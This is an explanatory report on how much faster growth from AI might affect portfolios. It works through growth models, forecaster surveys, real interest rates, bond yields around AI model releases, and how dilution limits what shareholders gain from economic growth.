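# Managing wealth and risk if AI makes economic growth many times faster

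## What much faster growth would mean for an investor

Workers saving for retirement, pension funds that owe their members an income for life, and universities that live partly off their endowments must all decide now how much to hold in shares, bonds and cash to pay for things decades away. The usual advice is based on a long record of steady growth. Income per person in the United States has risen by roughly 2% a year for 150 years (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Some economists think artificial intelligence could push growth to 10%, 30% or more a year, while others expect it to be one more useful technology in an economy that keeps growing at its old pace. Whichever group is right in the long run, the current rush to build data centres could end in a crash.

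Here, a growth acceleration means a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate of output from about 2% to 10% or more. Doubling times show how large that difference is. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate number of years output takes to double, and the table gives exact figures.

| Yearly growth | Output doubles in | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years |
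|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | 190 times |

At 2% the economy does not quite double over the life of a thirty-year mortgage. At 30% it doubles eleven times.

### Why economists disagree about whether this can happen

In today's economy a second excavator adds little without a second driver. Firms can accumulate machines but not workers, so the supply of workers, and the slow improvement in what each can do, limits growth. Transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most paid work with effects on growth at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, would remove that limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out the simplest case, in which machines substitute perfectly for people:

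output = A × machines + B × workers

A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that society reinvests, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, the economy grows at s × A − d. Suppose a machine builds half of another machine each year, people reinvest 30% of output and 5% of machines wear out. Growth is then 15% minus 5%, or 10%. If a machine can build a whole copy of itself in a year and people reinvest 35%, growth is 30% with the same wear. Neither result needs any new invention, and if A keeps rising, growth keeps speeding up. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as machines take over production, although wages may rise or fall.

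Land and raw materials do not stop this process in the short run, because they earn less than 5% of income. In a version of the model by Trammell and Korinek where land stays essential, growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to things people cannot accumulate. If that share is 67%, roughly its level today, technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of 1.5% a year. If it falls to 5% because only land is left, the same progress produces growth of 20% a year.

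AI could also speed up research, including research on AI. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would hasten the change but might not cause it alone. One condition, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double the supply of automated research labour. Otherwise, each round of progress yields less labour than the next round needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds physical and human limits, such as too little computing power for experiments, or AI agents that lack a researcher's taste in choosing problems.

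The main case against explosive growth concerns what economists call weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others. How far one task can stand in for another is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they set at 0.3 (below 1, every task is essential). If machines became infinitely good at tasks that now take a share c of all costs, output would rise by the factor

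(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, and making it free and unlimited would add less than 1% to output. If cognitive work that a remote worker could do is a third of the economy, infinite automation of all of it would add about 19% to output. Spread over ten years, that one-off gain would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

The result depends heavily on σ. Automating cognitive work raises output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti's measurements are also uncertain, because they estimated how many tasks firms automated each year by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate were half their estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than workers in private business would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

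Their simulations, which let automation speed up research, give two paths. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The two camps therefore largely agree that growth takes off once every essential task is automated, but they differ on how soon that will happen. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on the same model, Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040 because automation may come earlier than Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews a model in which growth can explode even with bottlenecks, provided automation moves quickly enough.

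### What forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents gave two growth forecasts, one with everything considered and one assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median answers for US growth, with the median low (10th percentile) and high (90th percentile) forecasts in brackets.

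| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2045–49 with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. Most official and private growth forecasts for 2025–29 are even lower than the economists' own, at between 1.9% and 2.1%. The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. They also cited an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

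Forecasts outside the survey vary far more. Karger and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about half if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) falls between these, extrapolating from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers to a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year.

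In the survey by Karger and colleagues, most of the disagreement among experts came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different views of how fast AI would improve. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead attributes the disagreement mainly to expectations about the technology, because AI researchers anticipate machines with general human abilities and most economists do not. The survey closed in February 2026, before much of that year's progress in AI, but better AI alone would not have changed the economists' forecasts very much, since their median growth forecast under rapid progress is still only 3.5%. The medians also don't show the tail of the distribution, which matters most for a portfolio. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, and the study capped such answers at 10% when it pooled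 them.

### What the statistics of late 2026 show

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The agency's estimate for the third quarter a month earlier was 3.4%. Growth often varies this much from quarter to quarter. It rose from 0.1% in early 2025 to 4% one quarter later, then fell to 0.2% by the end of that year, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

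Productivity, or output per hour worked, is the better place to look for an effect of AI. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate, reported in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the full year it rose 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff study mostly finished in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has contributed little so far and attribute the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI.

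The AI boom has so far added little to US output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices, the gain was about 0.6%. That gain built up over more than two years, whereas a growth acceleration would need an extra eight percentage points every year.

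### The investor's vocabulary

A share fund that gains 7% while prices rise by 3% has a *real return* of about 4%. If cash paid 4% that year, the fund's *excess return*, its return minus the return on cash, was 3%. The *equity premium* is the average excess return that investors expect from shares. A real return of 4% increases what a saver can buy, but the saver's wealth still shrinks relative to an economy that grows faster than that. After twenty years at 4%, wealth has a little more than doubled, while an economy growing at 10% has become almost seven times as large. The saver can then buy about twice as many manufactured goods but perhaps much less land.

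*Volatility* is the standard deviation of yearly returns, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average, and its square is the variance. A fund that alternates between gaining 25% one year and losing 15% the next has an average return of 5% and a volatility of 20%. But $100 becomes $125 and then $106.25, so wealth grows by only about 3% a year. For moderate swings, the growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the variance, which here is 0.05 − (0.20 × 0.20 / 2) = 0.03.

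A portfolio that falls by 50% must gain 100% to get back to where it started, so the doubling times above are also the recovery times after such a fall. Recovery takes 35 years at 2% a year and seven years at 10%. Anyone who has to sell during the fall, to pay rent or pensions, may never recover.

*Discounting* converts a future payment into its value today. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 due in ten years is worth $82 now, because $82 invested at 2% grows to $100. At 3% it is worth $74, about 9% less. *Duration* is roughly the percentage of value lost when interest rates rise by one point. For a single payment, it is close to the number of years until the money is due, so pensions due in forty years swing in value far more than a two-year bond. If a growth acceleration pushed up real interest rates, as Trammell and Korinek's model implies, distant payments would be worth less today,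 which would hurt the people owed the money and help those who owe it.

Finally, *risk aversion* is a number, gamma, for how strongly an investor dislikes uncertain wealth. Suppose a coin toss either doubles $100 or halves it, for an average outcome of $125. An investor with a gamma of 1, who cares about the logarithm of wealth, is indifferent between the toss and keeping the $100. With a gamma of 2 the toss is worth only $80, and with a gamma of 3 about $69. Two people with different gammas can therefore sensibly hold quite different portfolios, even if they agree on every forecast.

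### Four states of the world

The models and forecasts suggest four broad outcomes to plan for. In *ordinary growth*, output rises by 2% or 3% a year and AI helps to sustain that rate. This is the median forecast of every group in the survey, and under it, shares priced for much faster growth would return less than their owners expect.

In *shared acceleration*, growth reaches 10% or more and most people gain. Trammell and Korinek show that this could happen if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, because plentiful machines would then make human work more valuable and wages would rise quickly with output.

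In *concentrated acceleration*, growth is just as fast, but most of the gains go to a few owners of AI, machines or land. Workers and the owners of existing firms suffer displacement, meaning they lose income or wealth to new technology and its owners. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute. A household that lives on its wages needs some other claim on output in this state, and it is far from certain that ordinary shares would provide one.

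The fourth state is *boom and crash*, in which investment runs ahead of revenue and share prices fall hard. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projected $10.3 trillion AI build-out from 2025 to 2032, larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms. In Furman's model, a reversal would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the next, well short of a recession, though he cautions that this is one model. Shareholders could lose far more than the economy does. Growth could still accelerate after a crash, but some investors would already have had to sell.

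Investors have to make their own estimate of how likely a growth acceleration is. They can't use the survey's 14% probability of rapid AI progress, because the typical economist expects growth far below 10% even if AI progresses rapidly.

Human extinction is a further possibility. Jones warns that weak links may hasten AI's dangers even as they delay its benefits, because damage to one essential link, such as the financial system, can bring down the rest. No portfolio pays anything after extinction, so the risk of it shouldn't affect the choice between shares and bonds. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of a boom and crash at 18% should treat the boom and crash as 20% likely (18/90) when choosing assets. The risk of extinction does affect how much to save, since a lower chance of surviving makes spending today more attractive.

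## What faster growth does to interest rates and bonds

A bond promises fixed payments, so its price depends almost entirely on the interest rate investors use to discount them. In the textbook account, faster growth raises real interest rates, which lowers the prices of existing bonds. But US government bond yields tended to fall in the weeks around new AI model releases between 2022 and 2025, and economists disagree about whether faster growth from AI would raise safe interest rates.

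### The textbook link

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and many would like to borrow against their future income. Interest rates therefore have to rise until enough people are willing to lend to them.

Economists make this precise by asking when someone would be just willing to lend a dollar for a year. They usually assume that the value of one more dollar of spending falls as spending rises, at a speed set by gamma (γ), the risk-aversion number. With a gamma of 2, a person who spends twice as much values an extra dollar a quarter as highly. People are also impatient, and rho (ρ) is the yearly rate at which they mark down the future for that reason alone. Lending is just worthwhile when

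(1 + r) × (next year's spending / this year's spending)^(−γ) = 1 + ρ

where r is the real interest rate. If spending grows at a rate g, taking logarithms gives r = ρ + γg. Growth is never certain, and people save more when they fear a bad outcome, because an extra dollar is worth most when money is short. Their caution lowers the interest rate, and the full equation is

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v

where v is the variance of the growth in spending. The table leaves out the uncertainty term and sets rho at 1%.

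| Yearly growth | Real interest rate, gamma 1 | Real interest rate, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

The uncertainty term hardly matters in ordinary times. If the volatility of spending growth is 2% a year and gamma is 2, the term lowers the interest rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At 10% volatility, it lowers the rate by two points. Volatility would have to reach about 28%, more than the usual volatility of the stock market, to cancel the rate's whole rise from 5% to 21%.

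Uncertainty matters much more for long-term rates, because a wrong guess about growth compounds. Suppose everyone thinks the economy has a 10% chance of growing at 10% a year for the next thirty years, and will otherwise grow at 2%. Average growth is then 2.8%, which would give an interest rate of 6.6% without the uncertainty term. Averaging over the two futures gives a thirty-year rate of only 5.3%, barely above the 5% rate if 2% growth were certain. After thirty years of 10% growth, people would be twenty times as rich as today, so a bond payment then would be worth almost nothing to them. The bond's price therefore depends mostly on the slow future. Even at fifty-fifty odds, the thirty-year rate is only 7.3%.

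A 10% chance of human extinction within thirty years also adds about a third of a percentage point to the interest rate, because nobody would be alive to value a bond's payment if extinction happened.

### What a rise in yields does to a bond

A zero-coupon bond, the simplest kind, makes one payment at maturity. At a yield of 3%, compounded continuously, $100 due in thirty years is worth $40.66 today. If the yield rises by three points to 6%, the same bond is worth $16.53, a loss of 59%. Estimating the loss by multiplying the bond's duration, thirty years, by the change in yield works only for small changes, and here it would give 90%.

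| Time to payment | Yield rises 1 point | 3 points | 8 points | 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −2% | −6% | −15% | −27% |
| 10 years | −10% | −26% | −55% | −80% |
| 30 years | −26% | −59% | −91% | −99% |

The two right-hand columns show what happens if growth is certain to rise from 2% to 10%, with a gamma of 1 and of 2. Ordinary bonds are less sensitive to changes in yields because they pay interest along the way. A thirty-year bond bought at a 5% yield loses about a third of its value if yields rise to 8%.

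Someone who holds an inflation-linked bond to maturity still receives all the purchasing power the government promised. They lose the higher return the money could have earned elsewhere, but that loss forces them to cut spending only if they have to sell early.

### Reading growth expectations from bond yields

If fast growth raises real interest rates, then real interest rates should show whether investors expect fast growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) builds a forecasting method on this idea. It considers one kind of AI that lifts world growth above 30% a year and another that causes human extinction. Expecting either would give people less reason to save, which should raise real rates. There is some direct evidence that people save less when they expect to die early. A new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives in Malawi led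 people to save more and spend more on education.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds from more than a dozen countries, along with professional forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries. They subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the data, and by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but many of them used short-term rates, which central banks influence, or estimated expected inflation from past inflation. The June 2026 version of the paper still finds a positive link, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025),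 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*.

A slope of about a half is much gentler than the slope of 2 in the table above, but bondholders would still lose heavily. If growth rose by eight points, real rates would rise by about 4.2 points and a thirty-year zero-coupon bond would lose 72% of its value. That estimate is not very reliable, because it extrapolates to an eight-point jump from the ordinary revisions to long-term growth forecasts that Chow and colleagues measured. When they compared one survey with the next, they left out any revision larger than half a point.

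*AGI and the EMH* (2023), an earlier post by the same three economists, considered why real rates were low at the time. It argued that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could bet on rising real rates. The ten-year real yield in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. On the line that Chow and colleagues fitted to past data, that yield implied growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade.

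The same yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, and the yield on an ordinary ten-year bond was 5.07%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The long-term average real yield is 0.99%, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). Extending the fitted line to 2.91% gives growth of roughly 4% a year, which is above the median forecast of every group in the survey by Karger and colleagues but far below 10%.

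The 4% is not a forecast, and Chow and colleagues warned against taking their own version of the calculation seriously. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February came from real yields rather than expected inflation. But yields can rise for reasons that have little to do with expected growth. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and an investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put their capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year. Tom Lawler, a housing economist, found that expected real rates began to climb at about the time this borrowing surged, but his analysis, reported in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), doesn't establish that one caused the other.

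Borrowing by AI companies could push up long-term yields in three ways, according to *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026). The companies sell long-term bonds, convert floating-rate loans into fixed-rate ones, and may crowd out banks that also want to borrow. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the effect is large. Investors now demand a higher yield on AI companies' bonds relative to government bonds than they did in 2025, so the two compete less directly. Doubts about the government's finances could also raise yields. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that investors have become less willing to pay extra for the safety of US government debt.

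The low yields of 2022 were also weaker evidence against a coming growth acceleration than they seemed. A 10% chance of a thirty-year growth acceleration would have added only about a third of a percentage point to the thirty-year rate, which is easy to miss among other things that move yields. By the same arithmetic, with a gamma of 2, a 15% chance that growth immediately jumps to 10% would explain the entire rise in the ten-year real yield since 2022, but so would a borrowing boom with no growth acceleration.

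The equation itself can also fail. It assumes that people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, but if AI brings desirable new goods, people may want to save for them. It also fails if people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, because growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable to them. Chow and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI makes some goods very cheap while others stay scarce, total growth is a poor guide to how much people will value money in the future.

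### What happened to yields when new AI models came out

Many things move yields from one year to the next, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at narrow windows around AI news. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around those dates, although under the textbook equation they would have risen if investors expected AI to speed up growth. The decline averaged more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, and lasted about six weeks afterwards. The early start is plausible because outside experts often had access to a model before the public did.

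Andrews and Farboodi tested in two ways whether chance could explain this. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year as the real releases, and counted how often these produced changes as large. They also kept the real dates but shifted the history of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. With a window of fifteen trading days on either side of each release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result this strong if releases had no effect is 4% in the random-date test and 8% in the shifting test. With thirty days on either side, the figures are 13% and 15%, too high to rule out chance.

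The pattern is clearer when the releases are sorted by whether they were good news for AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi judged this by whether the expected arrival date of general AI on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell around the 17 good-news releases, and the random-date test gives a probability of under 1% for that result in the shorter window. Yields barely moved around the other 13.

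The result holds when any single release is left out, but leaving out some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. It also holds after controlling for economic news, stock market volatility and the tone of press coverage. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a lasting reaction.

The effects of model releases are small compared with ordinary movements in the bond market. Between 6 and 16 November 2026, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92%, nearly three times the average effect of a release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). A fall of 0.1 percentage points in its yield raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%. The sample also ends in December 2025, before most of the rise in yields that came with the borrowing boom.

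Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the study and complicates it. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, so that anyone can download and run it, while developers of closed models keep the weights private. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren found falling yields around closed model releases, as they did, but rising yields around open ones. Their own list contains no lab whose flagship models were open, although adding Meta and DeepSeek, which released open models, gave similar results.

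### Competing explanations for the fall

Taken literally, the textbook equation implies that good news about AI made investors more pessimistic about growth. With a gamma of 2, a fall in yields of about 0.1 percentage points per release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 points in expected yearly growth, or almost 1.5 points over 30 releases. Since forecasters put US growth at around 2% to 2.5%, investors would have had to cut their growth expectations by more than half. The surveys show no such drop, and Andrews and Farboodi regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

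The equation could also mean that each release made investors think extinction, or a world of such plenty that money loses its value, was less likely. Each release would have had to lower the annual probability by about 0.1 percentage points, which is again a large change. Andrews and Farboodi could test whether this was the only cause. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds are both worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should move their prices in the same proportion. The ratio of the two prices changed, so there must have been another cause as well.

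*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond manager PIMCO, estimates that about half of the decline in long-term yields around AI releases came from a fall in the term premium, the extra yield that investors demand for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. PIMCO thinks AI may increase the demand for safe assets because people save more when their future is uncertain.

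In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, makes the more radical argument that AI could lower the safe interest rate even as growth speeds up. The textbook equation treats the economy as one person whose spending grows at the average rate. In Maresca's model, the gains from AI go mainly to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the safe rate live largely off wages that AI erodes. When growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, the safe rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. The textbook equation gives a similar result if g is the spending growth of the people who buy bonds. If rho is 1%, gamma is 2 and those people expect their spending to shrink by half a percent a year, the safe rate is 1% + 2 × (−0.5%), or zero, however fast everyone else gets richer.

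This model explains how good news for AI could lower yields. It might also help explain Björkegren's finding, since open models could spread the gains more widely, but that link is speculative. For a bondholder, the more important point is that the effect on yields is "negative and muted for all maturities", so long-term bonds gain little even when the short-term safe rate collapses. Andrews and Farboodi describe a related model by Ricardo Caballero, in which AI makes rich people richer, they save most of the gain, and the extra saving pushes interest rates down. In that model, yields can fall while most people's prospects improve.

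Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). They see a government bond as a claim on future tax revenue minus public spending, much as a mortgage-backed security is a claim on homeowners' payments. Faster growth raises tax revenue quickly but spending slowly. Official estimates suggest that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, which makes the debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield.

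By their calculation, an extra 0.1 points of yearly growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even if real interest rates rise along with growth. They estimate that yields would fall by about 0.7 points, though elsewhere in the article they say 1 point. With the smaller number, investors would have to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.01 points to explain the 0.09-point fall in yields they measured around 17 releases. That is much easier to believe than a collapse in expected growth.

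However, other markets don't support the idea very well. If AI news made a US government default less likely, the price of insurance against one should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government bond yields should have widened after good AI news, but it narrowed slightly. Inflation-linked yields also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the fall in yields. The theory also depends on what Congress does with the extra revenue. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the budget surpluses of the late 1990s, and it could do the same with a windfall from AI. The calculation covers changes in growth of up to one percentage point, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of 10% growth.

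Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, so people race to accumulate capital beforehand. They accept lower earnings on capital in exchange for a larger share later. A household that lends its money gives up some of that advantage and wants compensation, so one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. AI displaces workers in both of his models, but safe lending reduces people's stake in the new economy in this one and protects them from losing out in the other.

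### What this means for holding long bonds

The release-day evidence suggests that investors react to AI news, and it counts against the idea that better AI always means higher yields. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if growth actually accelerated. A change of 0.1 points after a product launch could reflect a slight shift in saving or in the government's finances, while growth of 10% could set off an investment boom that has a much larger effect than either.

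Very long bonds could also lose much more than they gain in a growth acceleration. If long-term real yields fell by half a point, which is a generous reading of "muted", a thirty-year zero-coupon bond would gain 16%. If they rose by 4.2 points, as Chow and colleagues' estimate suggests, it would lose 72%. Before counting interest, a holder would come out ahead on average only if the fall in yields were at least four and a half times as likely as the rise. Current research doesn't justify that much confidence in either direction. Very long bonds can still be worth owning as protection against a crash, but they are a poor way to prepare for fast growth.

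The choice is easier for money with a known purpose and date. Suppose a saver needs $100 to keep its purchasing power and grow a little over ten years. An inflation-linked bond yielding 2.91% turns it into $133 in today's prices if the saver holds it to maturity, whatever happens to yields. Lending for short periods and reinvesting would leave only $100 if real rates soon fell to zero, and about $200 if they soon rose by 4.2 points. The short-term lender does better in the textbook case and worse in Maresca's 2026 model, but a saver who holds the ten-year bond doesn't have to guess which is right.

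Investors in inflation-linked bonds also don't have to predict inflation. With an ordinary ten-year bond yielding 5.07% and an inflation-linked one yielding 2.91%, the ordinary bond pays more only if inflation averages less than about 2.2% a year. AI could lower inflation by making goods cheaper, or raise it if the building boom strains supplies of power, chips and labour.

Betting against long bonds is risky as well. An investor who borrows them to sell at today's prices must pay their yield of around 5% a year, and loses money if yields fall, as they did around the 17 best releases. Even an investor who correctly expects growth to reach 10% could lose, because the bet also depends on who receives the gains and how much of them the government and the AI companies want to borrow.

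## How much of the growth reaches shareholders

Unlike a bond, a share has no fixed payments. Its owner gets part of whatever profit the company makes, so faster growth can raise both the payments and the rate at which investors discount them. Shareholders gain only if the payments rise enough to outweigh the higher discount rate, which depends on how much of the extra output goes to companies whose shares they already own.

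### Why share prices can rise or fall

Suppose a company will pay a dividend D next year and then raise it by g every year, and investors want a return of r. The second payment is worth D × (1 + g) / (1 + r)² today, the third D × (1 + g)² / (1 + r)³, and so on. Adding up the whole series gives

price = D / (r − g)

as long as r is larger than g. Here r is the safe real interest rate plus the equity premium, and both r and g exclude inflation.

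A share that will pay $4 next year is worth $100 if r is 6% and g is 2%. Suppose economic growth then rises permanently by two percentage points. Under the textbook equation for interest rates, r rises by two points if gamma is 1 and by four if gamma is 2. The estimate by Chow and colleagues from past data implies a rise of about one point. The table shows the share's new price, which depends on how much of the extra growth reaches its dividends.

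| Extra growth in dividends | r rises 1 point | r rises 2 points | r rises 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (all of it) | $133 | $100 | $67 |
| 1 point (half) | $100 | $80 | $57 |
| None | $80 | $67 | $50 |

The price goes up in only one of the nine cases. *Economic growth and equity returns* (Ritter, 2005) cites a similar argument that an unexpected improvement in growth prospects should lower share prices, because it raises r. A lower price isn't always a lasting loss. In the top right-hand case, the share falls to $67 but then returns 10% a year instead of 6%, so after about eleven years an investor who reinvests the dividends has as much money as if nothing had changed.

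The formula is not very useful for much faster growth. If g rose to 10% for ever and r rose by the 4.2 points that Chow and colleagues' estimate implies, the share would be worth $2,000, but a further rise of 0.2 points in r would halve that. No economy grows at 10% for ever, so the price would depend on how long the fast growth lasted, which the formula leaves out.

US share prices already reflect high expected growth. In May 2026 the dividends of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, were 1.06% of its price. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add a 5% equity premium to the 2.7% real yield on thirty-year government bonds, which gives a required return of about 8%. To justify the price, dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year forever, or by 4.6% if the equity premium is 3%. Both figures overstate the growth in total profits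 that investors need, because companies also buy back their own shares, which raises dividends per share even if profits don't grow. But the gap between the required return and dividend growth is now only about one percentage point, and widening it by another point would cut the price almost in half.

Changes in what investors will pay for a dividend can easily have a much larger effect on share returns than differences in growth. NBIM, the manager of Norway's oil fund, found that growth measured over ten-year periods stayed near 3% a year between 1985 and 2005 in a group of 19 countries, while ten-year real returns on their shares ranged from slightly negative to more than 13% a year.

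### New companies and new shares

Existing shareholders also miss some of an economy's growth because it comes from companies they don't own yet. If total profits grow by 3% a year and the number of shares grows by 2%, dilution reduces the growth in profits per share to about 1%.

In *Earnings Growth*, Bernstein and Arnott (2003) measured dilution in two ways. They first compared economic growth with growth in dividends per share in 16 countries from 1900 to 2000, separating the countries that wars had heavily damaged. All figures in the table are yearly averages after inflation.

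| Countries | Output growth | Growth in dividends per share | Gap | Return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 damaged by war | 2.7% | −1.4% | 4.1 points | 4.0% |
| 7 others | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.3 points | 6.4% |
| All 16 | 2.8% | −0.5% | 3.3 points | 5.1% |

The second measure used a database of US shares. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, the total value of the market grew 5.49 times as much as the average share price, so companies had created about four and a half new shares for each old one. The number of shares therefore grew 2.3% a year, the same as the gap in the seven undamaged countries. Total US profits had stayed at 8% to 10% of output since 1929, apart from the Great Depression, so they kept up with the economy, but a growing part of them belonged to owners of new shares.

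Dilution doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. A company that sells new shares at a fair price receives cash for them, so its old owners hold a smaller slice of a bigger company. The measurements may also exaggerate the problem. Ritter points out that companies joining the S&P 500 tend to pay lower dividends than the ones they replace, which lowers the index's dividend growth. Still, because of dilution, an investor can't expect to earn the dividend yield plus the economy's growth rate.

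Bernstein and Arnott argued that rapid technological change could dilute shareholders in peaceful countries as war did in the others, because new technology makes factories and equipment obsolete and owners have to put in fresh money to replace them. They expected this to cancel any benefit of faster growth to existing shareholders. They were reasoning by analogy with wartime destruction, though, and had no data on a technological acceleration. They were writing about the internet boom, when people hoped for an extra point or two of growth. If output grew by 10% a year, dilution would have to exceed nine points a year to leave shareholders worse off than they were in the seven undamaged countries.

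Profits could also take a larger share of output than in the past if machines replaced workers, as in Trammell and Korinek's simplest model. If profits rose from 10% to 40% of output over twenty years, that alone would add about seven percentage points a year to their growth, although such a rise could happen only once. The record since 1929 is no guide to how much of that gain would go to companies listed today.

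### Growth and returns across countries

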